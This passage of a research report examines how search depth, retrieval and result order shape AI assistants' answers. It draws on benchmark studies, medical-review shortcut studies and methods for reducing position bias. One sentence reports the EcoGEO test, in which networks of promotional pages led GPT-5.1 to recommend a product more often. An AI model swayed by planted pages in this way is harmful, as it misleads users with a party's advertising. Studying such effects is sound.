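Raising the search limit from one to three increased average accuracy by 11 to 19 points. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that the gains flatten after about three searches. That fits HotpotQA, but on the other two datasets removing the limit added another 5 or 6 points. The effect also varied by model. On HotpotQA, removing the three-search limit raised o4-mini's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Qwen 3 14B's by 5. GPT-4.1-mini scored 84 to 86 percent on TriviaQA whatever the limit, perhaps because it could already answer most of the questions without searching.

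Extra budget did much less in a test with harder questions, mainly because the agent left it unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. The limit applied separately to searches and to page opens:

| Limit | Accuracy | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
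|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 10, with a running count of what is left | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, so deeper searching can hardly explain the 2-point gain in accuracy. Some of that gain may be noise, since accuracy at the highest limit varied by about a point between runs. The agent typically stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck.

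For the last row, the researchers showed the agent how many searches and page opens it had left, along with brief advice on how to use them. With a limit of 10, it then did as well as it had with a limit of 100. It made slightly more searches but opened almost twice as many pages. The test doesn't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the advice.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), which uses a similar set of questions about Korea, reports an equally weak effect. Doubling the limit from 10 search calls to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. The choice of search backend mattered far more for the first model. Switching backends, with the limit still at 10, lowered its accuracy by 12 points and raised the second model's by 3.

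### When the deciding evidence arrives

Checking what each search found helps explain why a larger budget helps in some cases and not in others. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that has 830 questions and replaces the open web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain enough information to work out each answer. Each search returned five results, and an agent could take up to 128 turns.

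Accuracy depended on whether the agent found the marked documents and had little to do with how much it searched. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate agent, at 74 percent, with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38 percent with a median of 33. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a marked document, those agents were right 73.8 percent of the time and the others were right 2.2 percent of the time.

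The agents found most of that evidence early, though not in the first few searches. By the fifth search, 29 percent of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs and 52 percent of GLM 5.1's had retrieved a marked document. By the 25th, every agent was within 4 to 10 points of its highest share. For questions this hard, going from 5 searches to 25 would therefore lead an agent to the right answer considerably more often, but going from 25 to 100 would help little. The median free ChatGPT answer in July used a single search, although most people's questions are much easier than these.

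Liu and Zhu also estimated how many correct answers would have been lost under a search limit. They counted the correct answers for which the agent had retrieved a marked document by a given search, plus the few that agents got right without one. Stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept at most 86 to 92 percent of each agent's correct answers, and stopping after 40 would have kept 97 to almost 100 percent. They calculated these figures from complete runs, assuming that an agent stopped early would still give the same answer, but it might do worse.

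Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, probably mostly because an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking, rather than because long searches cause errors. In 48 to 64 percent of wrong runs, the agent never retrieved a marked document. The pattern also appeared on the open web, where the researchers gave 200 BrowseComp questions to four of the agents. GLM 5.1 got 64 percent right with about 65 tool calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 61.5 percent right with about 81.

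What a model searched for often mattered more than how many searches it ran. One question asked for the bird of a state, which it described through clues such as its capitol's height, its population growth and its border with a region of another country. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches. More searches about Uttarakhand would not have helped it. Kimi K2.6 went through American states one by one and reached the correct answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird, after 37.

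This kind of error is common on BrowseComp. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced about 78 percent of failed runs to the stage before the agent had found a reliable direction. A better retriever can help at that stage. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) found that stronger retrievers raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches agents needed.

Agents are also poor at deciding when to stop searching. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling the small model Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but whether it stopped did not depend on the evidence it had found. A larger search budget helps little if an agent stops too soon, and it mostly adds cost if the agent can't tell when to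 give up.

### Questions with no answer or no agreed answer

BrowseComp questions always have an answer, so an agent that keeps searching is looking for something that exists. But users also ask questions that nobody can answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these are about the future, some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and others leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. The researchers counted a response to these questions as correct if the model did not give a definite answer.

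As o4-mini's search limit rose in steps from 0 to 19, its accuracy on the answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at about seven. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct responses fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent. Average accuracy across the two groups rose from 57.4 percent with no search to 60.9 percent with up to three, then stayed between 60.0 and 60.8. The differences beyond three searches are too small to show a real decline, but the model used roughly twice as many tokens per correct response with a limit of 19 as with a limit of three.

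Searching the web can mislead a model when a question has no known answer, because the web mostly records what people know. Among the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13 to 22 percent indicated that there was no answer. Models correctly declined to answer 89 to 99 percent of the time when everything they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but only 16 to 20 percent of the time when everything seemed to support some answer. A longer search can therefore turn a correct "nobody knows" into a confident wrong answer, by collecting more pages that look relevant.

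The budget experiments did not test contested judgements. The nearest evidence is *DeepTRACE* (2025), which compared products' quick search and deep research modes on debate questions. The deep research modes were less overconfident, but most of their answers were still one-sided (54.7 percent for GPT-5, 63.1 percent for YouChat and 94.8 percent for Copilot). The modes differ in more than depth, so the comparison can't show how much the extra reading contributed.

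More searching can also expose an agent to more pages from an interested party. *EcoGEO* (2026) tested networks of web pages built to promote a product, and GPT-5.1 recommended that product more often when it had a larger search budget.

### The same prompts in different ChatGPT modes

Users can change how deeply ChatGPT searches by switching modes, and the answers then differ a good deal. In its August 2026 replay, RESONEO gave identical prompts to four ChatGPT modes and compared the brands each answer named. Search Engine Land reports Jaccard similarities of 0.25 to 0.37 between modes. Two answers that name ten brands each would have four in common at 0.25 and a little over five at 0.37.

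Someone looking for a product could therefore get quite different suggestions depending on the mode. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search depth, because the modes also differ in their model, search index, tools, instructions and computing budget. Free Think and paid Thinking at medium effort retrieved about the same number of results, but from different indexes. If that pair was among the four, its similarity was no higher than 0.37 despite the similar depth.

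RESONEO also does not report how much the answers vary between identical runs, and the similarity scores between modes mean little without that baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's candidate pages differ widely between identical runs, and the brands probably vary too. If two runs of the same mode had a similarity of only 0.35, switching modes would have little effect, but if it were 0.80, the effect would be large.

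A cleaner test would fix the model, index and instructions, change only the number of searches or page opens, and repeat each setting many times. The effect of depth would be how much more the answers differ between settings than between repeated runs of one setting. Developers can set such limits through OpenAI's developer interface, but the result might not apply to the ChatGPT app. When RESONEO ran its prompts through both, the overlap between the interface's answers and the app's was only 0.23 to 0.27.

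Brand overlap also only loosely measures whether the conclusion changed. Two answers might recommend the same product first but list different alternatives, or list the same brands but recommend different ones. Researchers would need to record the main recommendation separately and judge which recommendation better fits the user's needs.

### Shortened searches in medical reviews

Medical researchers have measured more directly how a shorter search affects a conclusion. A systematic review tries to find every relevant study on a question, and often combines their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Full searches take a long time, so several teams have tested what happens when reviewers take shortcuts.

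Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the searches for 60 reviews of treatments published by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough reviews. They ran each search in 14 shortened forms, using one or more of the databases MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, with or without checking the reference lists of the studies they found. When a shortened search missed studies, they recalculated the results and asked the review's authors whether their conclusion would change.

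*Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) compared the numerical results for 47 of the same reviews. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) took 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses, removed the studies that a shortcut would have missed, and recalculated the treatment effect without repeating the searches.

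| Shortened search | What changed | Share of reviews | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embase only | Conclusion changed or became less certain | 27% | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues |
| All three databases and reference lists | Conclusion changed or became less certain | 8% | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues |
| One database plus another or reference lists | Conclusion reversed | 2% | Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues |
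| Each of the 14 forms | Effect reversed or impossible to calculate | 6–13% | Ewald and colleagues |
| PubMed only | Effect changed by at least 5%, or no data left | 19% | Marshall and colleagues |
| Last five years only | Effect changed by at least 5%, or no data left | 81% | Marshall and colleagues |
| Largest trial only | Effect changed by at least 5%, or no data left | 66% | Marshall and colleagues |

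Reversals were rare, and a loss of certainty was more common. The 2 percent figure is about one review in 60, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 9 percent. Ewald and colleagues got an identical estimate from shortened searches in 34 to 79 percent of reviews, depending on the form of search. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, however, set a limit of 10 percent on the share of conclusions that could change. When they counted lost certainty as a change, every form of search failed that test. The fullest form had a rate of 8 percent, but its interval reached 18 percent. Decision-makers seem to want a similar standard. In a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, cited by Marshall and colleagues, the median acceptable risk of a wrong answer from a faster review was 10 percent.

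These figures probably understate how often a deeper search would change an assistant's answer. The shortened searches still used curated databases of medical research, and the reviewers did not stop at the first ten results. They also had a method for combining studies that gives more weight to more precise ones, whatever their rank. All 60 reviews had reached a conclusion, so the sample left out questions with too little evidence for one.

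The trials that a shortcut misses may also matter less than the pages that an assistant misses. Ewald and colleagues suggest that large, influential trials are easier to find than small ones. They note that missing some trials at random makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it in either direction. Marshall and colleagues found no consistent bias from any of their shortcuts. This resembles the earlier example in which rank was unrelated to view, but we can't assume the same of a web ranking. Even a comprehensive search can be biased, because many trials are never published and their results tend to be less favourable.

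However, an assistant has an advantage over the reviewers in these studies because their finished reviews are already on the web. If a good, current review is among the first results and the assistant reads it, that one page can give the conclusion of a comprehensive search. Relying on a single trial is riskier. In the test by Marshall and colleagues, keeping only the largest trial changed the estimated effect by 30 percent or more in a third of cases.

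### Where depth matters most

Longer searches matter most when the deciding evidence is unlikely to appear near the top of the results. One such case is choosing the best of many options, because an agent may stop at the first acceptable one. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on tasks in which the best product was deep in 88 pages of results. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on these tasks, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the stated requirements but was not the best one. The user would have had no sign that a better product existed.

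A model can also stop searching too early when it finds a simple claim that takes several records to check. In *DRNOISE*, one false summary reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of supporting records fell from 45 to 16 percent. When the model had all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly, so it could usually work out the right answer from the full evidence.

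Giving GPT-5.4 a general instruction to verify what it found recovered only part of that loss, raising its score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Instructions to treat summaries differently from underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, though the researchers wrote them knowing what the trap was. A user who asks whether a company met its delivery targets would therefore gain more from a search that checks the delivery records than from one that collects more summaries.

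Broad questions may also need deeper searches than narrow ones. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, three people each carried out a rapid review of three topics. On two focused questions about cancer, all three reached the same conclusions as the full Cochrane reviews, though with less certainty on one question. On a broad public health question, only one of the three agreed with the full review. Three topics are too few for a general rule, but the result makes sense because studies of a broad question use more varied terms, so a short search can easily miss a whole group of them.

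Finally, each source matters more when there are few of them. The meta-analyses that Marshall and colleagues used had a median of four studies, so missing one could remove a quarter of the evidence. A twentieth report of a football result would not change an answer, but few pages may cover a rare disease, a new treatment or a local dispute, so one more relevant page could.

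## Methods tested for weakening the effect of order

Suppose an assistant reads five results about a court ruling, and the only page that reports a successful appeal is at rank 6. Rearranging the five pages can't help, because the model never receives the sixth. If that page is at rank 4 and the model doesn't use it, rearranging may be enough to fix this.

A remedy can address a position effect, a ranking bias (the search backend puts the wrong pages on top) or a shortage of evidence (the needed text never reaches the model). Giving the model more results (a larger k) and telling it to seek counter-evidence, both tested in earlier experiments, mainly address the shortage. The methods below change the model's input, the model itself, the ranked list or the way the model reads results.

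### Asking in several orders

The simplest way to counter a position effect is to give the model the same items in several orders and combine the results. *Found in the Middle* (2023) shuffled a list several times, had the model rank each version, and took the ranking closest to all the others. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. For short answers, a majority vote can combine the results. *Hearing the Order* (2025) rotated the options in multiple-choice questions for models that take audio input and used a majority vote, which gave higher accuracy than a single order.

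A majority vote across different orders makes an answer more stable, but not always more accurate. Adding votes helps only if the model is right in most orders, and makes a wrong answer more likely if it is wrong in most. Disagreement between the answers may be more useful than the vote. In Xiao and Yu's test with two conflicting results, a second search with the results swapped would often have produced a different answer, and the assistant could have told the user that the evidence was close.

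Each extra order requires the model to read the whole input again. Five orders of the titles and snippets in a typical instant ChatGPT answer would need about 3,500 tokens, but five orders of six opened pages would need about 75,000. The number of orders needed also varies. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that one ranking model performed best after combining six to eight orders. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model choosing among candidate database queries made the same choice from two differently ordered lists only 33 percent of the time, even after combining four orders and applying a tie-break rule.

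These tests of combining answers cover ranking and choosing from a list. Long answers about disputed questions are harder to combine because they can't be merged by voting.

Shuffling the passages once, without combining results from several orders, only changes which passage benefits. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to an answer when the sources conflicted. In conflicts of perspective, the first item after shuffling still accounted for 47 percent of the total contribution for Llama 3.1 8B, and the second for 27 percent. An earlier study found an even spread after shuffling, so position may matter more when sources disagree.

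*Lost at the End* (2026) separated the effect of a passage's position from that of its retrieval rank for questions about images. When a distracting passage misled the model, it was usually the one listed first. When the researchers moved the retriever's top result elsewhere, the model chose it no more often than the baseline rate. Shuffling therefore targets the right cause in such cases, but after a single shuffle, whichever passage lands first still has the advantage.

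### Training on every order

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, moved the shuffling into training, so that the finished model needs to answer only once. They first measured the effect of order on Llama 3 8B, with the top five Wikipedia passages for each question and fewer than 1,000 tokens of text. They kept the passage with the answer in one place and rearranged the other four. Rearranging led to a wrong answer in 51 percent of cases when the passage with the answer was first and in 86 percent when it was fourth.

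Those figures are compatible with the small changes in average accuracy that Cuconasu and colleagues found, because individual answers can change without moving the average much. Zhang and colleagues' measure also appears to count a question if any order produces a wrong answer, and it may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order. It therefore overstates the harm done by any one order.

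Stable-RAG trains a model in five steps:

1. The model reads each training question with its five passages in all 120 possible orders. The method records the model's internal state, a long vector of numbers, just before the model starts its answer.
2. A technique called spectral clustering groups similar states. The similarity of two states is exp(−(1 − cos θ) / σ), where θ is the angle between the vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as they diverge. The data determine the number of groups, with a minimum of two.
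3. The model writes out one answer per group, from the state nearest the group's centre. This avoids writing 120 answers.
4. The method compares these answers with the correct one and builds a pair of answers, one to prefer and one to reject.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The pair depends on what the model answered across the orders:

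| Answers across orders | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Question not used | Question not used |
| Some right, some wrong | Most frequent right answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, but the passages contain the answer | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, and the passages lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |

Across three question sets and two retrievers, Llama's average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 52.3 percent, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 48.1 to 50.3 percent. Most of Llama's gain came from ordinary preference training, which teaches the model to prefer right answers without comparing orders. That training alone raised its average to 50.3 percent. Comparing orders added about 2 of the 6.7 points, and it lowered accuracy by a point on one of the six combinations of question set and retriever.

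Training with Stable-RAG also left much of the sensitivity to order in place. The rate at which rearranging the passages produced a wrong answer fell from 51 to 28 percent with the correct passage first, but only from 86 to 73 percent with it fourth. Pos2Distill, an earlier method that trains a model to use badly placed passages as well as it uses well-placed ones, reduced these rates to almost the same levels, but Stable-RAG was more accurate.

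The method reduces a position effect but can't supply missing evidence, though it can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when evidence is missing. On questions that the original model couldn't answer and for which it had no evidence, the trained model declined to answer 22 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when training left out the examples that reward "I don't know".

Training took about two hours per pass through the data on two professional graphics cards, not counting the computing time needed to run every order beforehand. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who only rents a model can't use it. Writing out all 120 answers instead of one per group raised average accuracy by another 0.5 to 0.8 points, but needed about three times as much labelling.

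In the same study, shuffling the retriever's results, which discards their rank, lowered accuracy for all seven methods on every question set. Stable-RAG lost 0.3 to 1.4 points. A model trained in the ordinary way on correct answers lost 2.3 to 5.7 points, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the top result. Ms-PoE, which changes how a model encodes position and needs no training, lost about 1 point.

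Cuconasu and colleagues had found no such loss of accuracy from shuffling, possibly because they laid out the prompt differently. They put the question after the passages, whereas Zhang and colleagues put it before them, next to the top-ranked passage. Shuffling results may therefore reduce accuracy with one prompt layout but not with another.

### Correcting the model's attention

An earlier approach left the order alone and corrected the attention that each position receives. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in a different paper that is also called *Found in the Middle*, examined Vicuna 7B, a small open model, with 20 documents per question. Its attention followed a U-shaped curve even when they shuffled the documents. They treated the attention on a document as the sum of two parts:

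attention(document, position) = relevance(document) + bias(position) + noise

One method estimates position bias by placing a meaningless dummy document in each position and recording how much attention the model gives it. Subtracting that amount from the attention a real document receives in the same position gives an estimate of the real document's relevance.

The correction showed that the model had detected relevant documents but had not made full use of them. When the correct document was in the middle of the 20, it ranked among the top three by uncorrected attention 21 percent of the time, barely above the 15 percent expected by chance. After the correction, it ranked among the top three 68 percent of the time. Using the corrected attention to write answers improved accuracy by up to 15 points on Natural Questions.

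Calibration removes part of a position effect but doesn't change the search ranking or the limit on results read. It also requires access to attention inside the model, which commercial services don't normally offer.

Later results weaken the case for using such methods on short lists. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which did not include calibration, Llama averaged 45.5 percent accuracy with Ms-PoE and 45.7 percent without it. Newer models also have less bias to correct, as the small gap for GPT-5.2 showed. However, Li and colleagues measured that gap with 19 random documents around the correct one. Documents that seem relevant but lack the answer tend to increase position effects, so the gap may be wider in real search results.

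Longer reasoning before answering can reduce the effect of order without changing the model's attention directly. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. In 38 percent, the version without reasoning failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28 percent it missed the most relevant document. The researchers could not explain the rest. Longer reasoning takes more computation and makes the user wait longer, which is a drawback for an assistant that has to answer in seconds.

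### Reranking with a language model

Unlike shuffling, a reranker can move a page from below the cut-off to above it. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, rankings by Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings, had an average nDCG of 43.1 out of 100 for the first ten results across ten question sets. First, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reordered the results and raised the average to 51.6. Tests by Cuconasu and colleagues with another reranker showed that such improvements can lead to better answers.

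A language model that reranks search results has position effects of its own. It reads about 20 passages at a time and is less likely to promote a good one near the end of its input. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to both the model's architecture and its training data, in which relevant passages tend to come early. When the model leaves passages out of its ranking, some systems append them in the retriever's original order, which adds to the bias.

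DebiasFirst makes two changes to training. It shows the model each passage in many positions, and it gives more weight to moves that the model rarely makes, such as from the bottom of the input to the top of the output. To set this weight, the method divides the training penalty for each pair of passages by the product of their ω values, where ω is how often a passage moves from a given input position to a given output position.

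To test how much the rerankers depended on the retriever's order, the researchers shuffled the results before reranking:

| Reranker | Score with results in the retriever's order | Score with results shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant trained without varied orders | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 | 1.3 |
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

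Discarding the retriever's original order lowered the score of the variant trained without varied orders by almost 10 points, to below the retriever's own 43.1. DebiasFirst lost almost nothing, but its even treatment of positions is a disadvantage when the retriever usually places the relevant passage near the top. RankZephyr ranked that passage better than DebiasFirst when it was already among the first three, and First and ListT5 did so when it was among the first four.

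Training against the bias worked better than combining several orders. A single run of DebiasFirst, the model trained this way, beat First with combined orders in all 20 trials on one set of test queries and in 17 of 20 on another. The training took seven hours on four graphics cards. Combining orders needs no training but requires extra runs for every query.

A reranker can reduce a ranking bias only if it doesn't share that bias. If pages supporting the wrong view match the question's wording best, a reranker that rewards close matches may keep them on top. A reranker can also relieve a shortage of evidence, but only from the results it receives. If the backend returns 100 results, the reranker can't promote the page at rank 101.

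### Choosing passages for what they add

Ordinary ranking scores each passage separately, so five copies of one press release can fill the top five places. Set selection chooses each passage for what it adds to those already chosen. Duan and colleagues used this method for the selection that covered all four viewpoints on corruption.

Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, describe a system of this kind at Baidu, the Chinese search company. It scores documents by how much they contribute to an answer instead of how closely they match the question. For example, when a user in Beijing asks for the deadline for registering a submission to an AI conference, the best match is the conference's deadlines page. But that page gives the deadline in another time zone, so the system also retrieves pages that explain the conversion, even though they don't mention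 the conference.

The system then checks whether each document is reliable and still valid. It extracts the useful passages, merges duplicates, groups the remaining passages by the part of the question they address, and divides the available space among the groups. It affects the ranking, the use of limited space, and the order in which the model reads the groups.

The researchers compared each change with the version it replaced. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share of answers that passed an automatic check. The last column shows the result of a blind comparison by people, as the share of questions on which they preferred the new answer minus the share on which they preferred the old one.

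| Change | Answers passing | Net preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by contribution to the answer, with a larger model | +4.8 | +2.0% |
| Extract useful passages from each page | +4.1 | +8.9% |
| Let a model combine scattered parts of a page | +2.2 | +2.0% |
| Select and organise passages as a set | +1.8 | +1.0% |
| Extract and organise in a single model | +1.5 | +2.8% |

People noticed the extraction of useful text most and set selection least. Set selection looked better on a measure of the retrieved documents, where the share of questions with a usable set rose by 7.2 points. But that measure counts redundant documents as useless, so removing duplicates raises it almost by definition. Zhong and colleagues give no margins of error, and the change to the ranking also introduced a larger model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new goal. The results also don't show how often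 an answer's conclusion changed.

Selecting text can remove evidence that the answer needs. A passage that looks weak on its own may become necessary when combined with another, but later steps cannot recover it once the system has discarded it. Zhong and colleagues give this as their reason for combining extraction and organisation in one model.

The system can also mistake repetition for support. Many web pages attribute the same opinion of Wuyi University to the education commentator Zhang Xuefeng, without any statement from him to support it. The system's claim check treated these pages as confirming one another, so it could accept the false attribution.

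Baidu also shuffles documents in a simulation that judges finished answers. To work out which documents contributed to a good answer, a model judges the documents in several random orders, and the system compares them again when the judgements disagree. The extra runs matter less there because no user is waiting.

### Filtering results with code

Anthropic's newer search tools have dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes a short program to process the results and reads only the program's output. The program could, for example, search several long pages for a figure and return the paragraphs around it.

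Published measurements show a large gain from dynamic filtering on hard searches. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compared two models with and without the method on BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA. DeepsearchQA asks for a full list of correct answers and is scored by F1.

| Model and test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 33.3% | 46.6% |
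| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| Opus 4.6, DeepsearchQA | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The average gain was 11 points, with 24 percent fewer input tokens. Price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says the cost depends on how much code the model has to write.

Filtering could help in several ways that the comparison doesn't separate. A shorter input contains fewer distracting passages, and a passage's position in it can affect the answer less. It also leaves space for more searches, which could find missing evidence. Filtering can't add a page that no search returned, and it doesn't correct the backend's ranking. Whether it reduces the effect of rank depends on the filtering program. A program that looks for a term in all ten results treats rank 1 and rank 10 alike, while one that keeps only the first three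 results creates a new, lower cut-off.

The program can discard relevant text that the model didn't know to look for. Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe, and the program keeps only paragraphs that contain the brand name. It would discard a page that reports the drug's withdrawal under its generic name, even if that page ranked first. Claude might have recognised the drug if it had read the page directly. Filtering by keyword is especially risky for contrary evidence, which may use different terms from the claim it contradicts.

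By default, the response gives developers a list of the results that the program processed, with their addresses and titles. The text of those results is encrypted, so developers can't read in the response what the program removed. A setting for agents omits the list as well.

Researchers could test for the danger by putting the discarded text back and checking whether the conclusion changes. They would need questions on which sources disagree, because BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA score answers against accepted facts.
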